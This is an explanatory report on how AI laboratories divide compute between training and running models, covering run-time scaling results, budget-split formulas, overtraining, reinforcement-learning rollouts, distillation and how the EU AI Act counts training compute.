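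But these plateaus come from comparing different models. One model may use more words than another for the same reasoning, so a flat curve across models does not prove that any one of them would stop improving with more run-time compute. Experiments that give the same model increasing amounts of run-time compute are a better test.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, repeated revision in a single thread raised accuracy from 34% at 60,000 tokens to 49% at 160,000 and 55% at 500,000, where it levelled off. Adding parallel threads raised accuracy to 61% at 7.6 million tokens. Because the model was the same, the first plateau was a limit of the single-thread method.

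Part of the remaining limit came from the model's mistakes in checking its own programs. In a test without revision, the model wrote eight programs per problem and judged each one eight times. At least one program was correct for 54% of the problems, but the system chose a correct program for only 48%. Training the model to check better would let it solve more problems with the same number of attempts.

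Looped models improve little after the first few passes through their repeated layers. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained a 140-million-parameter model with varying numbers of passes. Its prediction error on held-out text fell from 3.28 with one pass to 2.97 with four, but only to 2.95 with eight. In the law they fitted to such results, the error approaches a floor as the number of passes increases.

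On some tasks, performance has so far kept improving as models use more run-time compute. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on attacks against two simulated computer networks. Performance rose up to the largest token budget, and increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. On a 32-step attack, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

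The news site The Decoder reports that in another AISI study, newer models gained more than older ones from larger token budgets. If more training compute explains the difference, training and run-time compute are complements on these tasks. But newer models also benefit from better data and training methods, and AISI did not isolate the effect of training compute.

The same study found that performance plateaued early on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where tokens beyond the standard budget did not help any of the models. According to AISI, more compute helps most where a model can verify its work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and helps very little where feedback is missing or slow. A plateau on one task is therefore weak evidence of a plateau on another, even for the same model.

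### Paying for the gains at every use

Even when training makes longer reasoning more useful, that reasoning costs money each time the model is used. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that most of the improvement in early reasoning models carries this recurring cost. Like Epoch AI, he assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the two.

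For each of three tests, Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and read off its score at the older model's length. The difference between that score and the older model's actual score is the gain from training. The rest of the reasoning model's improvement is the gain from longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
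|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI split the gain evenly between the two sources after running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off. But even in that mode, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so part of the gain credited to training came from longer output. Ord's method corrects for this. The straight line exaggerates longer reasoning's share of the gain on Mock AIME, because scores cannot rise in a straight line forever, but he reports that it still accounts for the larger part with an S-shaped curve.

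The two gains require very different amounts of compute. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning barely added to total training compute, whereas the longer reasoning on MATH used about 30 times as many tokens per answer. A company can spread the cost of training over more customers, but each additional customer adds to the cost of running the model.

The percentages are less reliable as a division of credit. Ord measures the gain from longer reasoning only after the reinforcement learning, and he says that this training taught the model to use longer reasoning productively. If the older model would have gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, the whole improvement could equally be credited to the training. When two inputs are complements, part of the gain comes from combining them, and which input gets credit for that part depends on which is counted first. Ord's figures are therefore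 good evidence that training and run-time compute were complements in the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model.

In later steps, the gains seem to have been closer to additive. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* reports that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. On two tests, o3 likewise needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. When performance is plotted against tokens on a logarithmic axis, this moves the curve to the left without making it steeper. Ord notes that results on the ARC-AGI puzzles also suggest the slope usually stays the same. He expected further reinforcement learning to become very expensive once it used as much compute as pre-training, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better results.

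Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost per use is real but may not last. It agreed that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer output. It added that this training also lets models complete tasks they could not do before with any amount of run-time compute, although those tasks often take many steps and are expensive at first.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance then falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it would cost $500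 two years later.

Smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, more concise reasoning and better chips all contribute to the decline. The trend might overstate the savings on ordinary work, because small models trained in this way do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be less robust on other tasks. Ord's point also still applies to a laboratory at the frontier. A customer can wait a year for a cheaper model, but a company that wants to sell the newest capability has to pay the high initial cost with each new generation.

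Epoch AI doubts Ord's finding of low returns to reinforcement learning, partly because it rests on a few data points from OpenAI's unnumbered charts. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was still a small part of training costs. In a separate study that Epoch AI cites, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. If laboratories have made similar progress since then, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would now cut run-time compute by more than the factor of three that Ord estimates.

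## How to divide one budget between training and running a model

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to divide it between training compute and run-time compute, even if both improve a model's answers. The best division depends mainly on how much of one is needed to replace a given amount of the other. In the simplest model of this choice, the number of tasks customers bring doesn't affect the division, though it greatly affects how much compute each task gets.

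### Deriving the best split

Suppose that a model's performance is

a × ln(T) + b × ln(R)

where T is training compute, R is run-time compute per task, and a and b are constants. This is the additive reading of the logarithmic rule, in which each input brings its own gain. If the model handles n tasks over its life, the laboratory uses T + n × R in total and wants to reach a given performance as cheaply as possible.

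Raising T by 1% costs 0.01 × T and adds about 0.01 × a to performance. Raising R by 1% on every task costs 0.01 × n × R and adds about 0.01 × b. At the best split, the last FLOP adds equally much in either use, because otherwise the laboratory could gain by moving it. Therefore

a ÷ T = b ÷ (n × R), which gives T ÷ (n × R) = a ÷ b

The ratio a ÷ b is also the exchange rate, since a laboratory that cuts T by one order of magnitude has to raise R by a ÷ b orders of magnitude to keep performance the same. Training should get a ÷ (a + b) of the budget. The last column below shows the share of the budget that an even split would waste.

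| Exchange rate | Training | Running | Waste from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 1.4 | 58% | 42% | 1% |
| 2.6 | 72% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 32% |

A laboratory does not need to know the rate precisely, because mistaking a rate of 1.4 for a rate of 1 wastes about 1% of the budget. This is much less than the uncertainty in any of the measurements.

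The ratio of training compute to total run-time compute does not depend on the number of tasks. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that better training adds little compute per query when a model answers billions of queries, whereas a few valuable queries can justify a great deal of run-time compute each. Both statements agree with the formula. With few tasks, each answer gets more run-time compute, but the total for running keeps the same proportion to training. If the number of tasks rises tenfold at an exchange rate of 1, the laboratory can hold performance steady by using 3.2 times as much compute for training and 3.2 times less on each task. Total training and total run-time compute then both rise 3.2 times.

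The best proportion stays the same as the budget grows, so with ten times the budget and the same number of tasks, the laboratory does best by using ten times as much compute for each of training and running. If it starts from an even split at a rate of 1 and instead puts all the new compute into training, training compute rises 19-fold, but the laboratory gets only 64% of the improvement it could have had. Within this model, putting everything into one use is never best, because an additional FLOP adds more to the result when it goes to a use that has less compute.

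However, a growing budget for running a model gives each answer more compute only if the budget grows faster than the number of tasks. If the total budget and the number of tasks both rise tenfold, training compute rises tenfold but each answer gets the same compute as before, so all of the improvement comes from training.

### Erdil's argument for comparable spending

In a 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil began by observing that a year of serving models took about as much compute as a year of training them. Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained language models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token in training took about three times as much compute as processing one in use. The match looked like a coincidence, because nothing obvious prevented one total from being a hundred times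 the other.

Erdil explained this with the trade-off between training compute and running compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 zettaFLOP for training and 100 for running. At an exchange rate of 1, it can use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for running, and customers will notice no difference. Its total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20. A laboratory that had spent almost everything on training could save as much by using less compute for training and more for running.

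The argument requires only that the exchange rate hold near the amounts of compute that laboratories use, which is a weaker assumption than the logarithmic formula. It also holds even if the estimate of that rate is far off. One use should get ten times as much compute as the other only if the rate is below 0.1 or above 10. Most measured rates are well inside those limits, although recalling facts is an exception.

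The argument is weaker as an explanation of what companies do. The token count came from one company in one year, and Erdil set aside the differences in size among the models it covered. The example also assumes that a laboratory can trade an order of magnitude of compute between training and running a model, about as much as Villalobos and Atkinson expected from a single technique. A laboratory much further from an even split may not be able to reach one.

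### Increasing returns from copies

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI argues in a follow-up analysis that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the amount of work AI can do at a given quality.

The derivation uses two assumptions. With training fixed, twice as many copies do twice as much work. And one order of magnitude more training compute can replace c orders of run-time compute, where c is the exchange rate. Together they imply that

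output is proportional to I × T^c

where I is the run-time compute of all copies together. If the company doubles both inputs at c = 1, it has twice as many copies and each FLOP they use does twice as much work, so output rises fourfold. At c = 1.4, output rises 5.3 times. For a fixed total of T + I, output is highest when T ÷ I = c, which is the same split as before.

Increasing returns strengthen the case for expanding both uses. Doubling the number of copies doubles a company's output, and so does doubling training compute if c = 1, so doing both quadruples it.

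Epoch AI shows that for this to work, the trade-off only has to hold while the ratio of training to run-time compute stays within fixed bounds, because both can grow without the ratio leaving them. But the returns cannot keep increasing forever, or the compute needed to write a token would eventually fall below one FLOP. For any kind of work, more training presumably stops making a useful difference at some point. The calculation also assumes that prices hold steady as output grows. If customers will pay only for a limited amount of work, the extra copies bring in less revenue.

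### How expected use changes the model

The laboratory also has to choose how large to make the model. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues' results suggested that a tenfold increase in training compute should go mostly into making the model larger, with 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

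Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer in 2022, after fitting their error law to more than 400 training runs. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as many of each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed much larger models such as GPT-3. People usually summarize the Chinchilla rule as 20 training tokens per parameter, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a later check of the fitting method found a ratio closer to 25.

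The rule follows from the same kind of balance as the split between training and running. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of it must give up about 1% of its training tokens for every 1% it adds to the parameters. At the best model size, the extra parameters remove as much error as the lost tokens add. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a more flexible error law but reaches the same formula for the best size given a training budget.

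The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute alone, as if nobody were going to use the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the compute for serving. They minimised

6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

for a given prediction error, where S is the number of tokens the model will read and write for customers over its life. Every parameter now costs compute twice, once in training and again in use, so the best model is smaller and trains on more data. Near the Chinchilla point, slight overtraining adds almost nothing to the training bill, but it makes every served token cheaper. In principle, any use at all therefore justifies some overtraining, although the saving is negligible until the model has served a fair number of tokens.

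In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total compute. By the two compute formulas, the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP less to serve, so it must take about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more to train.

If a model must match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and trains on 2.84 times as much data, which cuts total compute by 28%. The published figures imply that training's share of the total rises from about a third to about 57%, so a method that assumes no exchange rate between training and running compute also leads to comparable amounts of each.

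*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) defines the break-even volume, the number of tokens a model must serve to make up for its extra training, as the extra training compute divided by the compute saved per served token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is 0.7 × 10^22 ÷ (1.2 × 10^10), or about 0.6 trillion tokens. The developer in the example expects to serve more than three times that many.

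Sardana and colleagues also tested whether small models keep improving when trained this long. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the error kept falling throughout, though only the smallest model was trained up to 10,000. The curves they fitted to runs of ordinary length overestimated the benefit of extra data in longer runs, so formulas based on ordinary runs probably recommend somewhat too much overtraining.

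Developers have moved a long way towards training smaller models on more data. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on roughly 290 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B on about 1,875. Ruiloba Portilla finds that recent models are consistently smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule implies, and argues that this is because laboratories want to run them cheaply. Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning may have pushed models to 100 times the Chinchilla level.

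### When each question gets many attempts

Sardana and colleagues counted every served token but assumed that quality depends only on training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (April 2026) introduces train-to-test scaling laws, which also account for the improvement from extra attempts at a question. The method sets one limit on training compute and another on run-time compute per question, then searches for the model size, amount of training data and number of attempts that perform best within both.

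For the paper, Roberts and colleagues started with 85 existing models and added 21 that they had heavily overtrained. The eight tasks had to be easy enough for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Four were public tests: LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, and three tests of mostly scientific questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other four, which were sets of 1,000 questions on simple knowledge, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning.

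The main comparison allowed 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 FLOP per question. On LAMBADA, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9% of the problems. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3%. By the compute formulas, the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts per question, while the larger one was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and could make only two. The overtrained models won on all eight tasks, but some scores were very low. On ARC-Easy, a school science test, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the Chinchilla model 0.07%.

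The overtrained models kept their lead after further training on the target task, which the researchers tried on three of the tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one form of this fine-tuning raised the best score among overtrained models from 1.2% to 66.8%, and the best score among Chinchilla models from 0.2% to 57.6%. Roberts and colleagues note that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The best amount of overtraining fell slightly after fine-tuning but remained far above 20 tokens per parameter.

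These laws do not determine how to divide one budget, because the two limits are separate and the laws do not include the number of questions. But they show that a laboratory planning many attempts per question has another reason to overtrain, besides the one Sardana and colleagues identified. This additional reason is weaker when no program can recognise a correct attempt.

### Where the assumptions fail

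**Overtraining saves less run-time compute the further it goes.** Once a laboratory has no ways left to reduce the compute its model needs to run, additional customers increase run-time compute without making more training worthwhile, so a larger share of the budget goes to running the model. Erdil considered this the most plausible way for his conclusion to be wrong.

The best split gives training a larger share of the budget when training also makes run-time compute more effective. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which more training data makes results improve faster with repeated attempts. In this model, the best plan puts more into training than it would if that rate of improvement were fixed, until more data stops increasing the rate.

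The rate also varies with the task and with how good the model already is, so Zhao prefers a separate estimate for each task. When extra run-time compute stops helping, new money should go to training, but the laboratory still has to pay for one answer per task without the extra compute. With enough customers, those answers alone can cost more than training.

A laboratory has to choose a model's size before it knows how many people will use it. Zhao and Ren show that for two models of equal quality with fixed costs per token, average demand is enough to decide which is cheaper on average. It isn't enough to determine the chance of saving money. Suppose the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, has a 90% chance of serving 0.1 trillion tokens and a 10% chance of serving 20 trillion. The average is about 2.1 trillion, well above the break-even volume, so the smaller model uses less compute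 on average even though it has a 90% chance of using more.

Uncertainty about demand therefore need not change the planned split, but it can change the actual one considerably. If a laboratory plans an even split and gets ten times the expected use at the same compute per task, running the model takes 91% of the total. If it gets a tenth of the expected use, training takes 91%. A laboratory that fears low demand has some reason to train less, because it pays for training before it knows the demand and can usually buy run-time compute later.

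**Models are soon replaced.** Replacing a model twice as often halves the number of tasks each one handles. In the logarithmic formula, the best split stays the same. At an exchange rate of 1, maintaining the same performance takes 1.4 times less compute to train each model, 1.4 times more on each answer, and 41% more in total each year. With overtraining, a shorter life moves the split toward training, because it is worth departing less from the Chinchilla rule when a model will serve fewer tokens. The split also moves toward training when a model's life is unexpectedly short. If a company plans an even split and a competitor makes its model obsolete halfway through its expected life, training will have used two thirds of the total compute.

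**A FLOP costs different amounts in training and at run time.** In the logarithmic formula, this difference doesn't change how the money is divided, only how much compute it buys. If a run-time FLOP costs 50 times as much as a training FLOP, an even split of money buys 50 times as many FLOP for training. But if chips became cheaper, the same money would buy more run-time compute, since most of a model's use comes after its training.

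Prices matter more for the choice of model size. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50% of their peak rate when training and reading prompts, but at only 1% when writing answers, which is at the low end of published figures. Under these assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3% more compute than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. When writing answers is this expensive, a laboratory should train a smaller model for longer. Running the model may still take a larger share of the budget than it would if compute cost the same for training and running, because using a smaller model can offset only part of the higher cost.

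**Training includes failed attempts and experiments.** The formulas count only one training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that companies also use compute for smaller experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Its evidence comes from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

If compute for experiments grows in proportion to the final training run, each extra FLOP in that run takes more than one FLOP from the budget. With two FLOP of experiments for each FLOP in the final run and an exchange rate of 1, half the budget should go to running the model, a third to experiments and a sixth to the final run. If experiments instead take a fixed amount of compute, experiments and the final run together should get more than half the budget. Experiments can also produce methods that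 improve a laboratory's later models, which is a reason to put more compute into experiments than a calculation for a single model would justify.

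## Run-time compute spent inside training and research

Training and run-time compute overlap because laboratories also run models in order to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data token by token, just as it generates answers for customers. Laboratories can also train a new model on answers that an older one took a long time to produce, or use models to do part of their research. The chips do the same kind of work in these cases as when they serve customers, but the spending counts as a development cost.

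### A round of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a training round as a loop, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch and learns from their scores. In GRPO, a widely used method, the weight of an attempt depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same problem:

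advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It then copies the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts. The model has to produce new rollouts for the next round because its parameters have changed.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups.

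By the usual formulas, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If a laboratory trained once on every token it generated, rollouts would use a quarter of the compute. Long answers don't change this share, because *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI hardware and software, uses formulas in which the attention term is also three times as large in training.

Rollouts took a much larger share of compute for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model whose rollouts came from volunteers' machines. The rollouts used about 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, or 82% of the total. By the formulas, that would mean more than 13 generated tokens for every token used in training. Each round called for 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, and the machines kept generating until they had a full batch of problems with mixed results. Discarded rollouts probably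 explain part of the high ratio, but the compute figure might also reflect the machines' capacity rather than the calculations they performed.

The INTELLECT-2 developers expect run-time compute's share of training compute to rise as models attempt harder problems, where fewer rollouts are useful. If a model solves each problem 1% of the time, it must generate 6.7 times as many rollouts as a batch contains to fill that batch with useful groups of 16.

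Rollouts take up an even larger share of the time. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the training of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Rollouts took 87% of the time in each round, updates 10% and copying the new parameters 3%. If Moonshot trained once on every token and used the same chips throughout, the chips calculated about 26 times more slowly during rollouts than during updates.

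The share depends heavily on how long the answers are. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short answers, while *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% for models that could write 32,000 tokens or more. According to *TAILROLL* (2026), rollouts took 50% to 76% of the time on a more recent set of workloads.

### Why rollouts leave chips idle

A model can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel when it trains on them, but it has to write them one at a time. During writing, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The memory each answer needs also grows with its length, from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes in Qin and colleagues' workloads. A system that starts too many answers at once runs out of memory and has to interrupt some of them, then repeat part of the work later, while starting too few leaves much of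 the memory empty at first.

The longest answers cause most of the remaining delay. Answers in Qin and colleagues' workloads ranged from a few hundred tokens to 96,000. In one workload, a few very long groups of answers accounted for almost half of the rollout time. In *RollPacker* (2025), three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. Chips that finished their short answers sat idle until the whole batch was done.

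*TAILROLL* gives a lower limit on the time a batch takes when the time for each answer is fixed:

time ≥ the larger of (total work ÷ number of machines) and (time for the longest answer)

Suppose a batch of answers would take 10 minutes if the machines could share the work evenly, but one answer takes 40 minutes. The machines are then idle at least 75% of the time. Doubling the number of machines raises this to 87.5% without finishing the batch any sooner.

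Better scheduling can make generation much faster. Qin and colleagues' system, which divides long answers into pieces and moves them between machines, raised the rate of generation by 44% to 104%. Developers can also keep generating while the update runs, often on separate machines, although some rollouts then come from an older version of the model. In a test with a small model, the INTELLECT-2 developers found no loss of performance when rollouts were up to four updates old. Qin and colleagues are more cautious and note that many developers still prefer to wait for each round to finish.

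### How performance grows with more reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how performance grows during this stage in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. In runs on 80 chips, 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model.

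The success rate followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. At B = 2, close to the value in one of their comparisons, the model has made 90% of the gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M.

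The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. From its first half, Khatri and colleagues predicted that the success rate would level off at 0.645, and it did level off near 0.65. A power law, the type of curve researchers normally use for pre-training, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Some changes raised the performance ceiling, while others mainly helped the model reach it with less compute. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. This suggests that reinforcement learning and the earlier stages of training complement each other, though the two models differed in more than size. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, so more run-time compute per rollout can make training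 more effective.

The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch doesn't matter in ordinary serving, but it distorts training updates. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

The curve describes one model that trains repeatedly on the same problems and is tested on similar ones. It does not set a limit for a laboratory that adds new problems or starts with a better model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger run, in which a model with 23.4 billion active parameters produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, 70 times as many as in Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Reflection saw no sign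 of a plateau, but the run may have ended well before performance neared its ceiling.

### Turning run-time compute into training

In distillation, a laboratory trains a new model to imitate an original model's output. If the original used a lot of run-time compute to produce that output, the new model may learn to give similar answers with less. The laboratory runs the long computation once and benefits for as long as it uses the new model.

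The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searches through thousands of positions before each move. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how DeepMind used this search to train the program. The program first played 25,000 games against itself with search. DeepMind then trained the program's network to predict, without searching, the moves that the search favored and the winner of each game. The improved network guided the search in the next 25,000 games, which produced still better moves to learn from.

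After 40 days and 29 million games, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, the level of a professional player. With search it reached 5,185. Search still added 2,130 points even after more than a thousand cycles had made the network much stronger.

A laboratory would want the same for language models because it can save compute over many questions. Suppose a model needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning to answer a type of question, and the laboratory wants a new model of the same size to answer in 500. It generates a million long answers with the old model, which takes 5 × 10^10 tokens, and trains the new model only on the last 500 tokens of each. The training takes as much compute as generating 1.5 × 10^9 tokens. The new model then uses 49,500 fewer tokens per question, so the savings equal the compute spent after about 1.04 million questions.

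If only one attempt in ten is good enough to keep, the method breaks even after about 10 million questions. A company that generates 100 billion tokens a day would produce that many short answers in little more than an hour. The hard part is making the short answers as good as the long ones.

Distillation works only if the long computation produces better answers than the model normally gives and the laboratory can identify them. Ord therefore expects it to work particularly well in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results. In other fields, a model could edit and grade its own drafts, but its grading mistakes would enter the training data. Distilling longer reasoning also cannot teach the model a fact it never learned, because the reasoning cannot supply that fact. Ord adds that repeated cycles might soon stop helping, take too long or require a larger model each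 time.

As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory succeed with the full loop on language models. He mentions unconfirmed reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

There is better evidence for single rounds of distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of R1, its large reasoning model. In tests by the INTELLECT-2 developers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 69.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 78.6% for R1. That model still reasons at length, so it has learned to reason like R1 rather than to answer without long reasoning. Reflection lists distillation as a stage of Beam's training, used to merge separately trained expert models into one. Neither example shows a laboratory repeatedly turning longer reasoning into better short answers, as DeepMind did in Go.

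### Agents that do a laboratory's research

A laboratory can also use its models as research agents, which write code, plan experiments and analyse results over many steps. No customer pays for this work, and its output need not become training data. The agents improve later models by helping to find better methods, so the cost of running them is a research cost. A good method can help many later models, whereas rollouts lose much of their value once the model has changed.

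The model in the earlier example has 100 billion active parameters and took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a laboratory runs 1,000 agents on this model and each processes a million tokens a day, they use 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or 0.8% of the compute for the training run. A discovery that made the next run of that size 1% more efficient would save more compute than the agents used. With 100 times as many agents, the annual total would be 81% of the training run. The experiments that the agents start need additional compute, and could use much more than the agents themselves.

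This compute belongs under development in a budget, although the chips run the agents the same way they run a model for customers. A laboratory that measures only the compute used to generate tokens would therefore overestimate how much goes to serving.

### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ord argues that growing run-time compute weakens such thresholds, in different ways depending on whether laboratories use it at deployment or during training.

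At deployment, extra run-time compute can make a model more capable than its training compute would lead one to expect. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more run-time compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks might be able to afford this, though Ord notes that current methods often stop improving before that point. He suggests that regulators test models with large amounts of run-time compute, or add a lower training-compute threshold for models whose training prepares them to reason at length. He doesn't conclude that governments should abandon such thresholds.

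Ord reads the Act as counting run-time compute inside a laboratory as training compute, but the Act requires oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore improve its best model considerably without anyone outside knowing. Ord recommends that companies disclose the current capabilities of their systems and their plans to improve them.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act partly address Ord's concern. If developers plan to place a model above the threshold on the EU market, the Commission expects them to notify it while they are still training the model. The concern applies more clearly to a model a company intends to keep for its own use.

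The guidelines also set out which compute a developer has to include:

| Use of compute | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores rollouts | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
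| Research that helps only through lessons learnt by humans | No |

Rollouts very probably count under the guidelines, including the discarded ones, although the guidelines do not mention them by name. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and rollouts are non-public data that a model generates for training. For INTELLECT-2, leaving out rollouts would have understated the compute for reinforcement learning by a factor of 5.5.

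The length of a model's rollouts can determine whether this takes it over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By the usual formula, Beam's pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If its 100 million rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens and Reflection trained once on all of them, the total would be about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would reach 10^25 FLOP if the rollouts averaged about 360,000 tokens.

Developers may also estimate compute from chip-hours, peak speed and average utilisation, with an error of no more than 30%. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because utilisation varies widely within a round. Using the time shares for Kimi K2, and again assuming one pass over every token, a developer who applied the update phase's utilisation to the whole round would overstate compute about sevenfold.

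According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, far below that threshold, but a run that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training would be well above it.

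The exception for parent models leaves a gap. Suppose a company trains a very large model for internal use and distils it into a small one for sale. If the parent has 500 billion active parameters and writes 2 trillion tokens, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on these tokens takes another 0.6 × 10^24. If the small model has no other training, its total of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, however much compute the company used to train the parent.

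The guidelines do not clearly settle whether compute used by research agents counts toward a model's training. The research exception covers compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory work on more efficient training. If an agent discovers a better method and applies it to the next model without a person learning from it, the exception does not seem to apply. Under the general rule, the developer would then have to count the agent's compute toward the next model's training, even though the same research would be exempt if people had drawn the lessons.

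## What training and running a model demand of a chip

A chip does very different amounts of useful arithmetic per second when it trains a model, reads a prompt or writes an answer, mainly because these jobs differ in how often the chip has to fetch data from memory. These differences are the physical reason for building separate chips for different jobs, which would make it harder for a laboratory to shift compute between training and running models.

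### Arithmetic, memory and links

Four properties of a chip matter most. Its arithmetic rate is the number of operations it can do per second, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read from memory per second. Its memory capacity limits the size of the model it can hold, and its links carry data to and from other chips when a model needs more than one chip.

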